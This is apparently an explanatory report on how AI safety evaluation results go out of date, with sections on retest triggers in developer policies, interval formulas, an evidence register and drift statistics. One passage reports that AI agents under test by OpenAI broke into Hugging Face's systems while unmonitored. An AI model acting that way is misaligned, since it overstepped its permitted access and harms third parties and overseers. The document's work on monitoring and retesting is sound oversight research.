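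The finished claim still leaves out how the evaluator graded the answers, so a reader who doubts the grading needs to see the answers. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each question, the test conditions, the model's response and its score. Later researchers could then find questions that have leaked or become too easy, and regrade old answers with a better grader. To show that this is practical, the paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses.

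### The cost of keeping reports up to date

Developers release models so often that retesting everything after each release would consume much of an evaluator's budget. Iacono agrees that full reruns would be costly and often unnecessary. He would match the effort to how sensitive the claim is, how much depends on it and how widely people will apply it. Most of the details in the rewritten claim take almost no effort to include, since the evaluator already knows the version, date and number of runs. A dated note that a newer model exists is also easy to add, and it's useful even if nobody can afford a new test.

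The sentinel bridge is harder to get right because a small sample can easily miss a real change. Suppose an update raises the true compliance rate from 2% to 5%, and the evaluator then repeats 100 of the 1,000 requests, chosen at random. The evaluator would expect two compliances at the old rate, and would need to see at least six to be reasonably sure that the rate had risen. At a true rate of 5%, there is only about a 38% chance of seeing six or more, so the evaluator would usually miss the rise.

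Iacono suggests choosing borderline requests instead, which should make the bridge more sensitive because the answers to those requests are the most likely to change. The result could show that a full retest is needed, but it would no longer estimate the overall rate. Iacono lists as an open question whether small bridges predict the results of full reruns.

Automation can reduce paperwork, which is why Reuel and colleagues extract most of their data from existing sources instead of asking evaluators to fill in forms. This only works for details that someone has already published, so software can't extract an end date or an owner from a report that omits them.

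### Details that developers withhold

Some details would help attackers or competitors. Publishing every harmful request and answer would give people a collection of tested attacks, and developers might train models on the requests, deliberately or not. The paper on item-level data calls for release only where it is legal and ethical, which could rule out most of the material in a test of dangerous abilities.

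However, none of the seven details in the rewritten claim requires the provider to reveal a harmful request. The configuration is the most sensitive detail, because a full description of the safety filter could help people get around it. The provider could keep the filter's design secret and publish only a version number, so readers would know whether the filter had changed but not whether the change mattered.

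Reuel and colleagues ask evaluators who withhold material to explain why and to say what other access they offer. They also suggest cryptographic commitments, in which the evaluator publishes a hash (a short code computed from a file) and keeps the file itself private. An auditor who later sees the file can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the file. This could show that a test set stayed the same between two dates, but not that it was a good test set.

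Commercial secrecy is a greater problem when it hides changes in the service. An outside evaluator can't report a routing rule that the provider never disclosed, as Iacono found. The evaluator should then write "unknown", so that readers at least know a repeat test might reach a different system.

### Caveats that nobody reads

A complete report may not help if readers see only the headline. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini without tools or web search and concludes in its abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and doctors and regulators repeat it. The methods section may name the model correctly, but few people who hear the conclusion will have read that section.

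Evaluators can make this less likely by putting the most important details in the sentence that people will copy. The full claim about the chatbot is too long for a headline, but "2.0% on 1 March 2026, version helper-2026-02-10" fits almost anywhere. It leaves out the conditions, but readers can still tell which version the result applies to and when it was measured.

Reuel and colleagues address the same problem with a summary view for policymakers, who said in interviews that they have little time for technical details. When the settings are missing, for example, the summary reads "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Each test also has three short notes on what it measures, its main caveat and its intended use. None of these is specifically about dates, so a reader could still miss that a result is old.

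More documentation could mislead readers. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a complete card as proof of a good evaluation, when it shows only that they filled in the fields. Similarly, an end date might lead readers to think someone has worked out how long a result will last, even if the provider picked the date arbitrarily.

### Whether the proposals improve decisions

Nobody appears to have tested how any of these proposals affects readers' decisions. Iacono says his own framework has not been tested this way. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, as a candidate standard open for comment. Reuel and colleagues received mostly positive feedback in interviews, but they recruited the participants through their own networks, and their paper gives the number of participants as 10 in some places and 12 in others. They plan more systematic user tests.

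The closest evidence comes from *What's documented in AI?* (2024), which analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The sections developers most often left empty included those on limitations and evaluation. The researchers then added detailed cards to 42 popular models with little or no documentation, and found a moderate association with more weekly downloads. Documentation may therefore affect what people do, but more downloads don't show that people chose better, because anyone who read about a model's limitations and decided against it would have lowered the count.

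Researchers could test this more directly by giving two groups of buyers the chatbot's March result, worded as the undated sentence for one group and as the full claim for the other. Both groups would also get a changelog that records the 1 May update, and the researchers would compare how many people in each group rejected the March figure. They would also need a second case in which nothing relevant had changed, because a reader who distrusts every old result would pass the first test but also reject findings that still hold.

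## When should a safety measurement be repeated?

An evaluator can repeat a safety test on fixed dates, after certain events, or at intervals that depend on how fast AI systems improve. Researchers have paid little attention to this choice. Only 14 of the 262 papers in *Beyond Component Testing* were mainly about temporal validity, compared with 105 about behaviour. The search terms can't fully explain the gap, because the query that supplied about half of the records included the word "drift". Most of the rules below therefore come from laws, company policies and older industries, and are based more on judgement than on experiments.

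### Fixed dates

New York City's bias audit for hiring tools expires after one year, regardless of whether the provider changes the tool in the meantime. The advantage of this rule is that anyone who knows the date of the audit can check whether it has expired.

The weakness of a one-year rule is that a tool can change between audits. If the provider changes it at a random point in the year, the employer relies on an outdated audit for six months on average, and for almost a year at worst. Under such a rule, the March test of the invented chatbot would have counted as current for ten months after the change on 1 May. If the tool hasn't changed, the employer pays for a repeat audit that adds little.

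Testing more often keeps results more recent but leaves less time for each test, and rushed tests are less valid. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, originally set a three-month interval between evaluations. On its page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished three days late and that the extra time helped its teams draw better performance out of the models. In October 2024, the company therefore extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

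The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. It commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. If Anthropic waited the full six months between reports, the latest report's coverage date could be about seven months old when the next one appeared.

### Events

Many company rules call for a new test when a particular event occurs, usually a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, has staff measure dangerous capabilities during every deployment it covers. Because releases have become more frequent, OpenAI wants tests that can keep up with them, along with "periodic deeper dives" to validate those tests.

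Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, though low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may be exempt. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and DeepMind believes the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To decide whether one is needed, staff look at features such as the model's size and general benchmark scores after each post-training run (further training after the main training). They may also run short versions of tests for dangerous abilities.

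The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk to be evaluated throughout their life cycle. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers run lighter tests at suitable trigger points. They carry out full risk assessments before they put a model on the market and again before they update its Model Report. The code is voluntary. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and that the European Commission could enforce the Act's rules for these models from 2 August 2026.

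Between its scheduled Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed. It also does so within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks.

| Policy | Fixed interval | Events that call for a new assessment | Link to the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
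| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | – | Trigger points, market placement, updates to the Model Report | – |
| Anthropic | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or internal use of a significantly riskier one | – |
| OpenAI | "Periodic" deeper dives | Each covered deployment | – |
| Google DeepMind | – | First external release, then later versions with a material gain in capability | May test more often or move its alert thresholds |

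A dash marks a rule that is absent or unconfirmed.

A safety test at release can come too late, because problems can arise during testing and development. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) discusses this incident and preliminary evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework already called for tests during development, and for safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. But an event can trigger a new test only if someone notices it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had never monitored the model that escaped. OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework.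 It now requires closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20% more computing power.

Small changes can also add up without triggering a new assessment. Suppose a policy requires one when an update raises a model's score by at least 10 points, and the developer releases five updates that each add 4. None of them triggers an assessment, but the final model scores 20 points higher than the one evaluators assessed. DeepMind avoids this problem by comparing each version with the last one that had a full assessment. With the same 10-point threshold, the third update would trigger a new assessment because the total increase would be 12 points.

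Events outside the company, such as a new jailbreak or a better elicitation method, can also make a result out of date. Developers who monitor a model after release can notice some of these events, but they are more likely to notice misuse that is already happening than an ability nobody has yet tried to elicit.

### Intervals based on the rate of progress

An alert threshold gives a warning only if the next test comes before a model reaches the dangerous level. The longest safe interval between tests depends on how far away that level is and how quickly models approach it.

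Suppose a developer considers an AI agent dangerous once its time horizon reaches 16 hours, and its best model now has a horizon of 4 hours. (Both numbers are invented.) If horizons double every *D* days, a horizon of *M* today will be *M* × 2^(*t*/*D*) after *t* days. Setting this equal to the dangerous level *L* and solving for *t* gives *D* × log₂(*L*/*M*). The developer also needs some time, *A*, to run the next test, interpret it and put safeguards in place, so

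longest safe interval = *D* × log₂(*L* / *M*) − *A*

Going from 4 hours to 16 takes two doublings, so the time needed depends on which estimate of the doubling time the developer believes. METR's January 2026 analysis gave 89 days for models since 2024. In May 2026, AISI estimated about four months for METR's 80% time horizon. METR's estimate for the whole period from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, slightly more than 207 days.

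| Doubling time | Time to reach 16 hours | Longest interval with 90 days to act | Alert threshold for tests every six months, with 90 days to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 178 days | 88 days | 1.9 hours |
| 4 months | 8 months | 5 months | 3.4 hours |
| 207 days | 414 days | 324 days | 6.4 hours |

If the developer could act instantly, a six-month interval would be too long only with the 89-day doubling time, and then by about five days. If the developer needs 90 days to act, the interval is also too long with a four-month doubling time.

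Ninety days is another invented number, but real companies need time to act. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many research projects related to Astra and cybersecurity also stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

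The last column turns the calculation around for a developer that has already decided to test every *T* days:

alert threshold = *L* / 2^((*T* + *A*) / *D*)

With the 89-day doubling time, the developer would need to treat any horizon above 1.9 hours as a warning, although the dangerous level is more than eight times as high. Many of these warnings would come long before any danger, so the developer might prefer to test more often.

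#### When growth isn't smooth

Both formulas assume that the developer's models improve smoothly and at a constant rate, but in practice models improve in steps. METR's estimate more than doubled in a single release, from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The rate can also change. If progress became twice as fast right after the test, 178 days would shrink to 89 days.

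Underestimating the horizon also shortens the margin. If the true horizon is *k* times the measured one, the developer has *D* × log₂(*k*) fewer days than it thinks. If the model in the example really has a horizon of 8 hours instead of 4, the developer loses one doubling time, which is half of its margin. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so errors of this size are common. Weak elicitation can cause larger errors. AISI's estimate of the frontier cyber horizon rose by about 2.8 doublings with a larger token budget, and an error that large would use up the whole margin.

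The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's decision to test less often. Testing every three months instead of every six brings the next result forward by about 91 days. But if the rushed test measures only half the model's true horizon, the developer loses at least 89 days of warning, and more if the doubling time is longer. Testing more often is therefore worthwhile only if the quicker tests are nearly as accurate as the slower ones.

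METR's January task suite is also unreliable above 16 hours, so a developer using it couldn't tell how far a model had gone beyond the dangerous level.

#### Compute as a clock

A developer can also measure progress by what goes into a model. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute counts both computing power and more efficient training methods.

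A rule that repeats a measurement after a set increase in effective compute adjusts automatically when development speeds up, while a calendar rule keeps the same dates. Anthropic's policy gives the example of a baseline year in which effective compute grows ninefold, and a year of doubled progress in which it grows 81-fold. A sixfold increase would take about 298 days at the first rate and 149 at the second.

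However, nobody can reliably predict what a model can do after a given increase in compute. Anthropic's early policy also mentioned a sixfold buffer, but the company later admitted that its methods couldn't confidently predict the buffer, and that in one area it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

Google DeepMind has since dropped the numbers, and by February 2025, in the second version of its framework, it promised to test the most powerful models "regularly". The April 2026 version says that the company "may" test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes the safety buffer too small. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card relied on that buffer when it extended its findings to later models. The framework also allows DeepMind to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the model is still far from the critical level. This makes sense if the threshold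 was too cautious, but each time a developer doubles a threshold, it shortens its warning by the time the measured capability takes to double.

Refusal rates can rise or fall from one version to the next, and a provider can loosen a filter overnight without making the model more capable. Evaluators therefore can't use doubling times or compute to decide when to repeat a refusal test.

### Requalification in aviation

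Aviation engineers have a stricter way to decide which changes matter. DO-330 applies to the tools they use to certify aircraft software, such as a program that checks code for errors. Such a tool does much the same job as the grader in an AI safety test. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* describes three cases, and the last column of the table applies them to a grader.

| What changed | Rule in DO-330 | Equivalent for an AI grader |
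|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Engineers can reuse the tool | The evaluator grades the same chatbot version with the same grader |
| Only the tool's surroundings | Engineers can reuse it if they show that the new surroundings are equivalent and its requirements still apply | The chatbot has changed, so the evaluator shows that the grader's error rates still hold |
| The tool itself | Engineers requalify the parts that an impact analysis identifies | The evaluator has a new grader and rechecks whatever the change could affect |

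To decide whether a change requires requalifying a tool, engineers ask whether it alters the relationship between the tool's output and what they are trying to certify. Requalification can therefore be necessary after a tiny change and unnecessary after a large one.

DO-330's rule would have caught the earlier error, in which the invented chatbot's longer refusals raised the grader's false-alarm rate. The grader hadn't changed, so the evaluator might have reused it without rechecking it. The rule would have required the evaluator to check the grader on the new answers before reporting a rate for June.

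The rule is harder to apply to an AI model. With ordinary software, engineers can trace each function to its code and show that a change doesn't affect some functions. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* quotes a European aviation report that describes the link between requirements and implementation in a machine-learning system as "statistical rather than deterministic". After a developer retrains a model, nobody can list the behaviours that stayed the same, so an honest impact analysis would usually call for rerunning most behavioural tests.

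### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices use a *predetermined change control plan* to define in advance which kinds of changes they may make to an algorithm and which performance results would require a new submission to the FDA. According to *Beyond Component Testing*, the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, while its broader guidance on managing AI devices over their life cycle is still a draft.

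For example, the plan for software that looks for strokes in brain scans might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on scans from new hospitals, as long as it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in an agreed test. If the retrained version finds only 93%, or if the manufacturer wants it to detect tumours as well, the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA.

A chatbot provider could similarly promise customers to update the model every month and not to release any version that complies with more than 3% of 1,000 harmful requests. Customers could then rely on the limit without following every update.

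Such a promise depends on how the provider handles failures. A version with a true compliance rate of 4% would have about a 6% chance of passing the test by luck. If the provider retested it with fresh requests after each failure, the version would have about a 45% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The plan would need to limit retries or count all the attempts together. It would also offer no protection against changes nobody had thought of, such as a new memory feature.

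### A register of evidence

An evaluator who repeats every test after every change will soon run out of time, especially if the failures being tested for are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 10% of cases, an evaluator needs 29 trials without a failure. Showing that it fails in fewer than 1% takes 299 such trials, and fewer than 0.1% takes 2,995.

*R-BED* proposes an Evidence Validity Register that limits repeats to the tests a change could affect. For each piece of evidence, the register records the configuration that produced it, its date, its owner, a review date and the components it depends on. Someone labels each dependency critical, relevant or peripheral. When a component changes, someone classifies the change as patch, minor or major, and the register then gives a default response.

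| Declared dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for new decisions until the evaluator reruns the test, but it can support an existing approval until a stated deadline. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim at all.

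#### A major model update

In the worked example in *R-BED*, an invented customer-service agent answers questions and issues refunds. A check on the company's server blocks refunds above a limit, and another stops the agent from reading other customers' accounts. Evaluators force 60 attempts to get past each check, and all fail. With 95% confidence, such attempts succeed at most about 6% of the time. The company then replaces the agent's model with a very different one.

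| Evidence | Dependence on the model | Response to the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above the limit in 60 forced attempts | Critical | Invalid |
| No access to other accounts in 60 forced attempts | Relevant | Retest |
| Monitoring drill | Peripheral | Review |
| Drill on how quickly the company detects a failure | None | No effect |

The claim that the server blocks excessive refunds goes back to "unresolved", and whoever approved the agent has to review that decision. The evaluators need to repeat two of the four tests. Until they repeat the test on other customers' accounts, its old result can't support giving the agent wider powers.

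These responses depend heavily on the declarations. The check on refunds runs outside the model and should work whatever the model does. An evaluator could reasonably argue that evidence about the check depends only slightly on the model, and declare the dependency peripheral. The same update would then call for a review instead of making the evidence invalid. But a new model might bypass the check with actions the old one never took. *R-BED* explains that the declarations in the example are assumptions chosen to reproduce the published responses.

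An evaluator under time pressure has a reason to declare dependencies weak. The register partly guards against missing declarations by requiring a retest after any change larger than a patch when a record lists no dependencies. It has no similar protection against a dependency that someone listed but underestimated.

Judging the size of a change is just as difficult. In April 2026, Anthropic added a single instruction to Claude Code. Most people would call this a patch, yet it contributed to a drop in code quality. If an evaluator had declared the system prompt relevant rather than critical, the register would have shown no effect. The register also doesn't track when several patches add up to a large change. *R-BED* advises organisations to set their own limit on accumulated changes.

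In the invented chatbot example, the register would have helped only if the provider recorded the change on 1 May. Suppose the provider had declared the March result critically dependent on the safety filter, then loosened the filter and classed this as a minor change. The result would have needed a retest, and the company that looked it up in June could not have used it for a new decision. If the provider had recorded nothing, the March result would have looked valid until its review date.

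*R-BED* therefore also keeps calendar dates, set by how much harm a failure could do. The interval formula accounts for severity only through the choice of dangerous level. For the highest-priority risks, the paper's example schedule calls for a monthly retest of safeguards and a new approval at least every 90 days. For the lowest-priority risks, it calls for both once a year. These schedules are illustrations, and nobody has tested whether the register improves decisions or how much work it takes to maintain.

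### Triggers that outsiders cannot observe

Customers and regulators can check a trigger for repeating a measurement if it is a calendar date or a public release, but usually not if it depends on a company's opinion of its own model.

For example, the 30 days in Anthropic's rule for internal models begin when the company *determines* that a model could pose significantly greater risks, which may be long after staff start using it. Suppose staff start using a model in July, and Anthropic makes that determination in September and publishes an analysis in October. The company would have kept its promise, but outsiders would have learned about the risk three months after use began. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a similar condition in the February version, under which Risk Reports covered internal models once Anthropic determined that they could pose significant additional risks. Under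 the July version, Anthropic must at least include any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, but outsiders still can't see when that use begins.

DeepMind's rule for later versions also depends on the company's own view of its reasons for accepting a risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, calls it an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

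*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found the same problem across the industry when it scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The scores measure what the policies promise, not what the companies do, and the companies discussed here have since revised their policies or are revising them.

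Vague triggers also make laws harder to enforce. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but that it's unclear what would count as a violation. A regulator can check whether a developer tested every six months by comparing dates, but if the policy requires a test when the developer believes that risk has materially increased, the regulator has to show what the developer believed.

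There is good reason to leave companies some judgement about when to retest, because nobody can list in advance every change that might make a model dangerous, and a precise rule can require attention to the wrong thing. Anthropic, for example, missed its three-month interval by three days but says the extra time produced better evaluations. A policy can keep its internal triggers and also set a latest date for the next test, so that outsiders can check whether the company met the deadline even if they can't check its judgement.

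Independent reviewers can check part of what the public can't see. Anthropic plans to commission a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer with access to internal records could confirm that an analysis appeared within 30 days of the company's determination. But the review covers procedures and not "substantive outcomes", so it might never address whether the company should have made the determination sooner. Employees may know more, since Anthropic promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of them, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously.

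Customers face the same difficulty with silent changes to a service. They can repeat a small test every month, but it may miss a moderate change and can't identify the cause. A rule like DO-330's would put the burden on the provider, which knows what it changed. For example, a safety result could expire after a month unless the provider confirmed in writing that the model, filters and default settings were the same, or showed that any change didn't matter. Customers would test again if the confirmation was missing. A provider could still give a false confirmation, but it would be specific enough for an auditor to check against the provider's records.

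## How can the uncertainty added by elapsed time be calculated?

Between one test and the next, people rely on the older result, and they need to know how far the true value may have moved since. An ordinary confidence interval can't help them. The usual standard error for a rate *p* measured on *n* requests is

√[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

The invented chatbot's March test found a rate of 2% on 1,000 requests, which gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. The formula for the standard error doesn't include time. The evaluator sent every request on 1 March, so the data contain no information about how the rate differs between days. The interval of 1.3% to 3.1% therefore covers only sampling error, and it doesn't widen between March and September.

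Four approaches account for some of the uncertainty that elapsed time adds. Each requires a number that can't be estimated from a single test, such as how much the rate varies from day to day or how fast it drifts.

### Variation between occasions

Suppose a chatbot's true rate fluctuates from day to day around a stable average, and an evaluator wants to estimate that average over several months. The evaluator tests on *k* days and sends *n* fresh requests each time. Each day's true rate differs from the average by a random amount with standard deviation τ, and each answer differs from that day's rate by a random amount with standard deviation σ. Averaging over *k* days and *nk* answers gives

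variance of the estimated average = τ²/*k* + σ²/(*nk*)

In a pass-or-fail test, σ² is *p*(1 − *p*), so σ is 14 percentage points when the rate *p* is 2%. The table uses a τ of 1 percentage point, which is an assumption.

| Test plan | Total requests | Ordinary standard error (points) | Standard error including τ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests on one day | 1,000 | 0.44 | 1.09 |
| 10,000 requests on one day | 10,000 | 0.14 | 1.01 |
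| 250 requests on each of four days | 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 100 requests on each of ten days | 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.54 |

An evaluator who tests on only one day can't get the standard error below 1 point, however many requests they send. Spreading 1,000 requests over four days gives a more accurate average than sending 10,000 on one day. Predicting the rate on a single later day adds another τ² to the variance, which raises the four-day plan's standard error to 1.20 points.

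These figures assume new requests each day. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated that differences between problems, rather than between repeated runs of the same problem, accounted for a share of 0.59 to 0.95 of the variation in models' scores on a programming benchmark. If the share were 0.8 for the chatbot, repeating the same 250 requests on four days would give a standard error of 0.96 points instead of 0.67. Repeating requests is still useful for detecting a change, because differences between the requests cancel out when the days are compared.

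The formula also assumes that the days are independent, which daily and weekly cycles in performance can violate. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months. They found no significant long-term drift, but daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variance in average performance. Together, these cycles moved the average score by up to 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1.

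If an evaluator tested such a service on four Monday mornings, the cycle would push all four results in the same direction. Averaging them wouldn't remove the error, but it would if the tests were run at random times of the week. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may reduce quality when their servers are busy, but customers can't check this. A single physics task also doesn't show how large the cycles are in a safety test.

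According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over more days reduces random variation within a chosen test design but not the effect of fixed choices, such as the scoring method. A biased grader, for example, biases the results on all four days. The formula also stops working if the provider replaces the model, because results from the old model can't be used to estimate the new model's average.

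### Estimating the spread between days

An evaluator can estimate τ by checking whether daily rates vary more than sampling error would predict:

τ² ≈ variance of the daily rates − σ²/*n*

Suppose the chatbot receives 250 requests on each of four days and complies with 3, 7, 2 and 8 of them. The daily rates are 1.2%, 2.8%, 0.8% and 3.2%, and their variance is 1.39 squared percentage points. Sampling error accounts for 196/250, or 0.78, of that variance. The remaining 0.60 is τ², so τ is about 0.8 percentage points.

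Four days are too few for a reliable estimate of τ. A rough 95% interval runs from zero to 4.3 points, so the chatbot could be perfectly stable or highly erratic. With 30 daily tests and the same variance, the interval would narrow to about 0.3 to 1.3 points.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) uses this kind of calculation to compare scores from seven providers' models. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts the models scored. An evaluator could use the same method with test dates in place of providers.

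Real data on how results vary between test dates are scarce. Facchini measured GPT-4.1's preference for founders from elite universities three times, with results of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.38. If every call counts as an independent observation, the estimated spread between occasions, τ, is about 0.05, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.35. Three occasions are too few to determine τ, even with thousands of calls per run.

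Borrowing τ from another service would also be risky. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) reran GPT-4o-mini on identical complaint texts and found that 97.2% of its decisions matched those of 19 October, with no change in the average. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests whether models can spot invented citations, found less agreement. It collected answers from two Anthropic models in May and September 2026 under the same model identifiers. On the inputs shared by both dates, one model gave the same label 90% of the time and the other only 75%. Labels that change in both directions can leave the overall rate the same, but *HALLMARK* treats the two dates as separate measurement sessions, not as repeated draws from one.

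### Drift since the last measurement

A rate may also drift away from its old value without returning to a stable average. The simplest model is a *random walk*, in which the rate changes by a small random amount each day, independent of the earlier changes. The variances of these changes add up, so the variance from drift grows in proportion to the time since the test, and the standard deviation grows with the square root of that time.

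A rate can't fall below zero, so it's easier to do the calculation in log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], and convert the result back. If *s* is the standard deviation of one month's change, then after *t* months

variance = 1/[*np*(1 − *p*)] + *s*²*t*

The first term is ordinary sampling error on the log-odds scale. Suppose *s* is 0.25, which is about half a percentage point when the rate is near 2%. For someone who relies on the March test on 1 September, six months later, the calculation is:

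- sampling variance: 1/(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 0.051
- drift variance: 0.25² × 6 = 0.375
- total variance: 0.426, for a standard deviation of 0.65

The log-odds of 2% are −3.89, so the 95% interval runs from −5.17 to −2.61. As a percentage, the interval is 0.6% to 6.8%, compared with 1.3% to 3.1% on the day of the test. Drift contributes 88% of the variance, so if the evaluator had sent 100,000 requests in March, the September interval would still be 0.6% to 6.4%.

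This model assumes that the rate is as likely to rise as to fall. There is some evidence from a related problem against extending a recent trend instead. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tried to use past versions of a machine-learning model to predict the parameters it would need for future data. Across tasks such as summarising news and classifying satellite images, no method consistently did better than using the latest version. They point out that without strong assumptions about how data change, the future can be arbitrarily different from the past.

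#### Estimating the drift rate

Repeated tests can show how fast a rate drifts and whether a random walk fits at all. If two tests are *d* days apart, the random-walk model predicts

average squared difference = 2 × noise variance + (drift variance per day) × *d*

An evaluator can plot the squared difference between each pair of test results against the number of days between the tests. A straight rising line fits a random walk, and its slope gives the drift variance. If the line rises and then levels off, the rate fluctuates around a stable average, and the τ formula is more suitable.

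In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) made a similar plot with absolute differences. He used five chatbot configurations from Mistral, Google and Anthropic through their consumer interfaces. Each one scored the long-term effects of 40 US presidential actions on a scale from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days.

For the Google and Anthropic chatbots, two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.39 points per action. Runs one day apart differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more, probably because Vasilyev changed the order of the actions each day. The difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points as the gap increased from one day to 25. An evaluator who compared a single pair of tests from different days could easily have mistaken the effect of the new order for drift.

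The average difference for Mistral's chatbot, by contrast, rose from 0.67 points at one day to about 1.0 at 25 days, mostly because of a single change to the system in the middle of the month. Vasilyev also found temporary changes in two Anthropic models. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave different scores and reported a different knowledge cutoff date. Claude Opus 5 answered more neutrally on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor. These changes left little or no trace in the interface.

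#### When the provider replaces the model

The random-walk model fails for sudden changes like Mistral's. In the invented example, the chatbot's compliance rate jumps from 2% to 5% on 1 May. The new rate is above the random-walk interval for that day, which runs from 0.9% to 4.4% based on the March test. The jump is about 21 times the standard deviation of a day's drift, so it is practically impossible under the model.

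By June the upper limit is just above 5%, but only because more time has passed. If the rate had jumped to 10%, it would have stayed outside the interval for about nine months. An interval based on drift measured in months when little changed therefore doesn't account for the effect of a replacement.

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an extreme case. It measured how strongly GPT-4o, acting as an evaluator, influenced AI agents that adapt to its judgements. The average effect was 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have updated the model without announcing it. Eight results of exactly zero also make a fault in the June test seem possible, although the researchers checked that the protocol and model identifier were the same. Tschisgale and Wulff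 had tested the same identifier for three months in 2025 and found no lasting drift.

An evaluator could also include the chance that the provider has replaced the model. If changes occur at random at the rate found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, a little under one per endpoint per year, an endpoint has about a 35% chance of at least one change in six months. But a single interval describes this badly, because the rate that the evaluation measures has probably either stayed close to 2% or moved to a value that evaluators can't predict from the old data. It's clearer to report the drift interval assuming the model hasn't been replaced, and to give the chance of a replacement separately.

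### Confidence that decays exponentially

Instead of widening the interval, Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, reduce confidence in the decision that the evidence supports. They illustrate this with the formula

confidence at time *t* = Conf₀ × *e*^(−λ(*t* − *t*₀))

Conf₀ is the confidence at the time of the test, *t*₀, and λ is the rate of decay. When confidence falls below a threshold set in advance, the organisation needs new evidence. Solving for that moment gives

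time until new evidence is needed = ln(Conf₀ / threshold) / λ

Suppose confidence starts at 0.95 and the threshold is 0.80. If confidence halves every six months, the result lasts about a month and a half. If it halves every two years, the result lasts about six months. The formula is therefore useful only if someone has estimated the decay rate, λ. Srivastava and Sah argue that organisations should estimate λ and use it to decide how often to recertify a system, but they don't estimate it themselves. Iacono didn't estimate a decay rate in his audit either, although his paper's title includes the term "half-lives".

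Researchers could estimate λ by agreeing on what it means for a finding to hold, then retesting many old findings of one kind. If 80 of 100 findings still held after six months, λ would be −ln(0.8)/6, or about 0.037 per month, for a half-life of roughly 19 months. An exponential curve has a constant failure rate, so a finding that has held for a year would be as likely to fail in the next month as a new one. This is doubtful if many findings fail together when a provider releases a new model.

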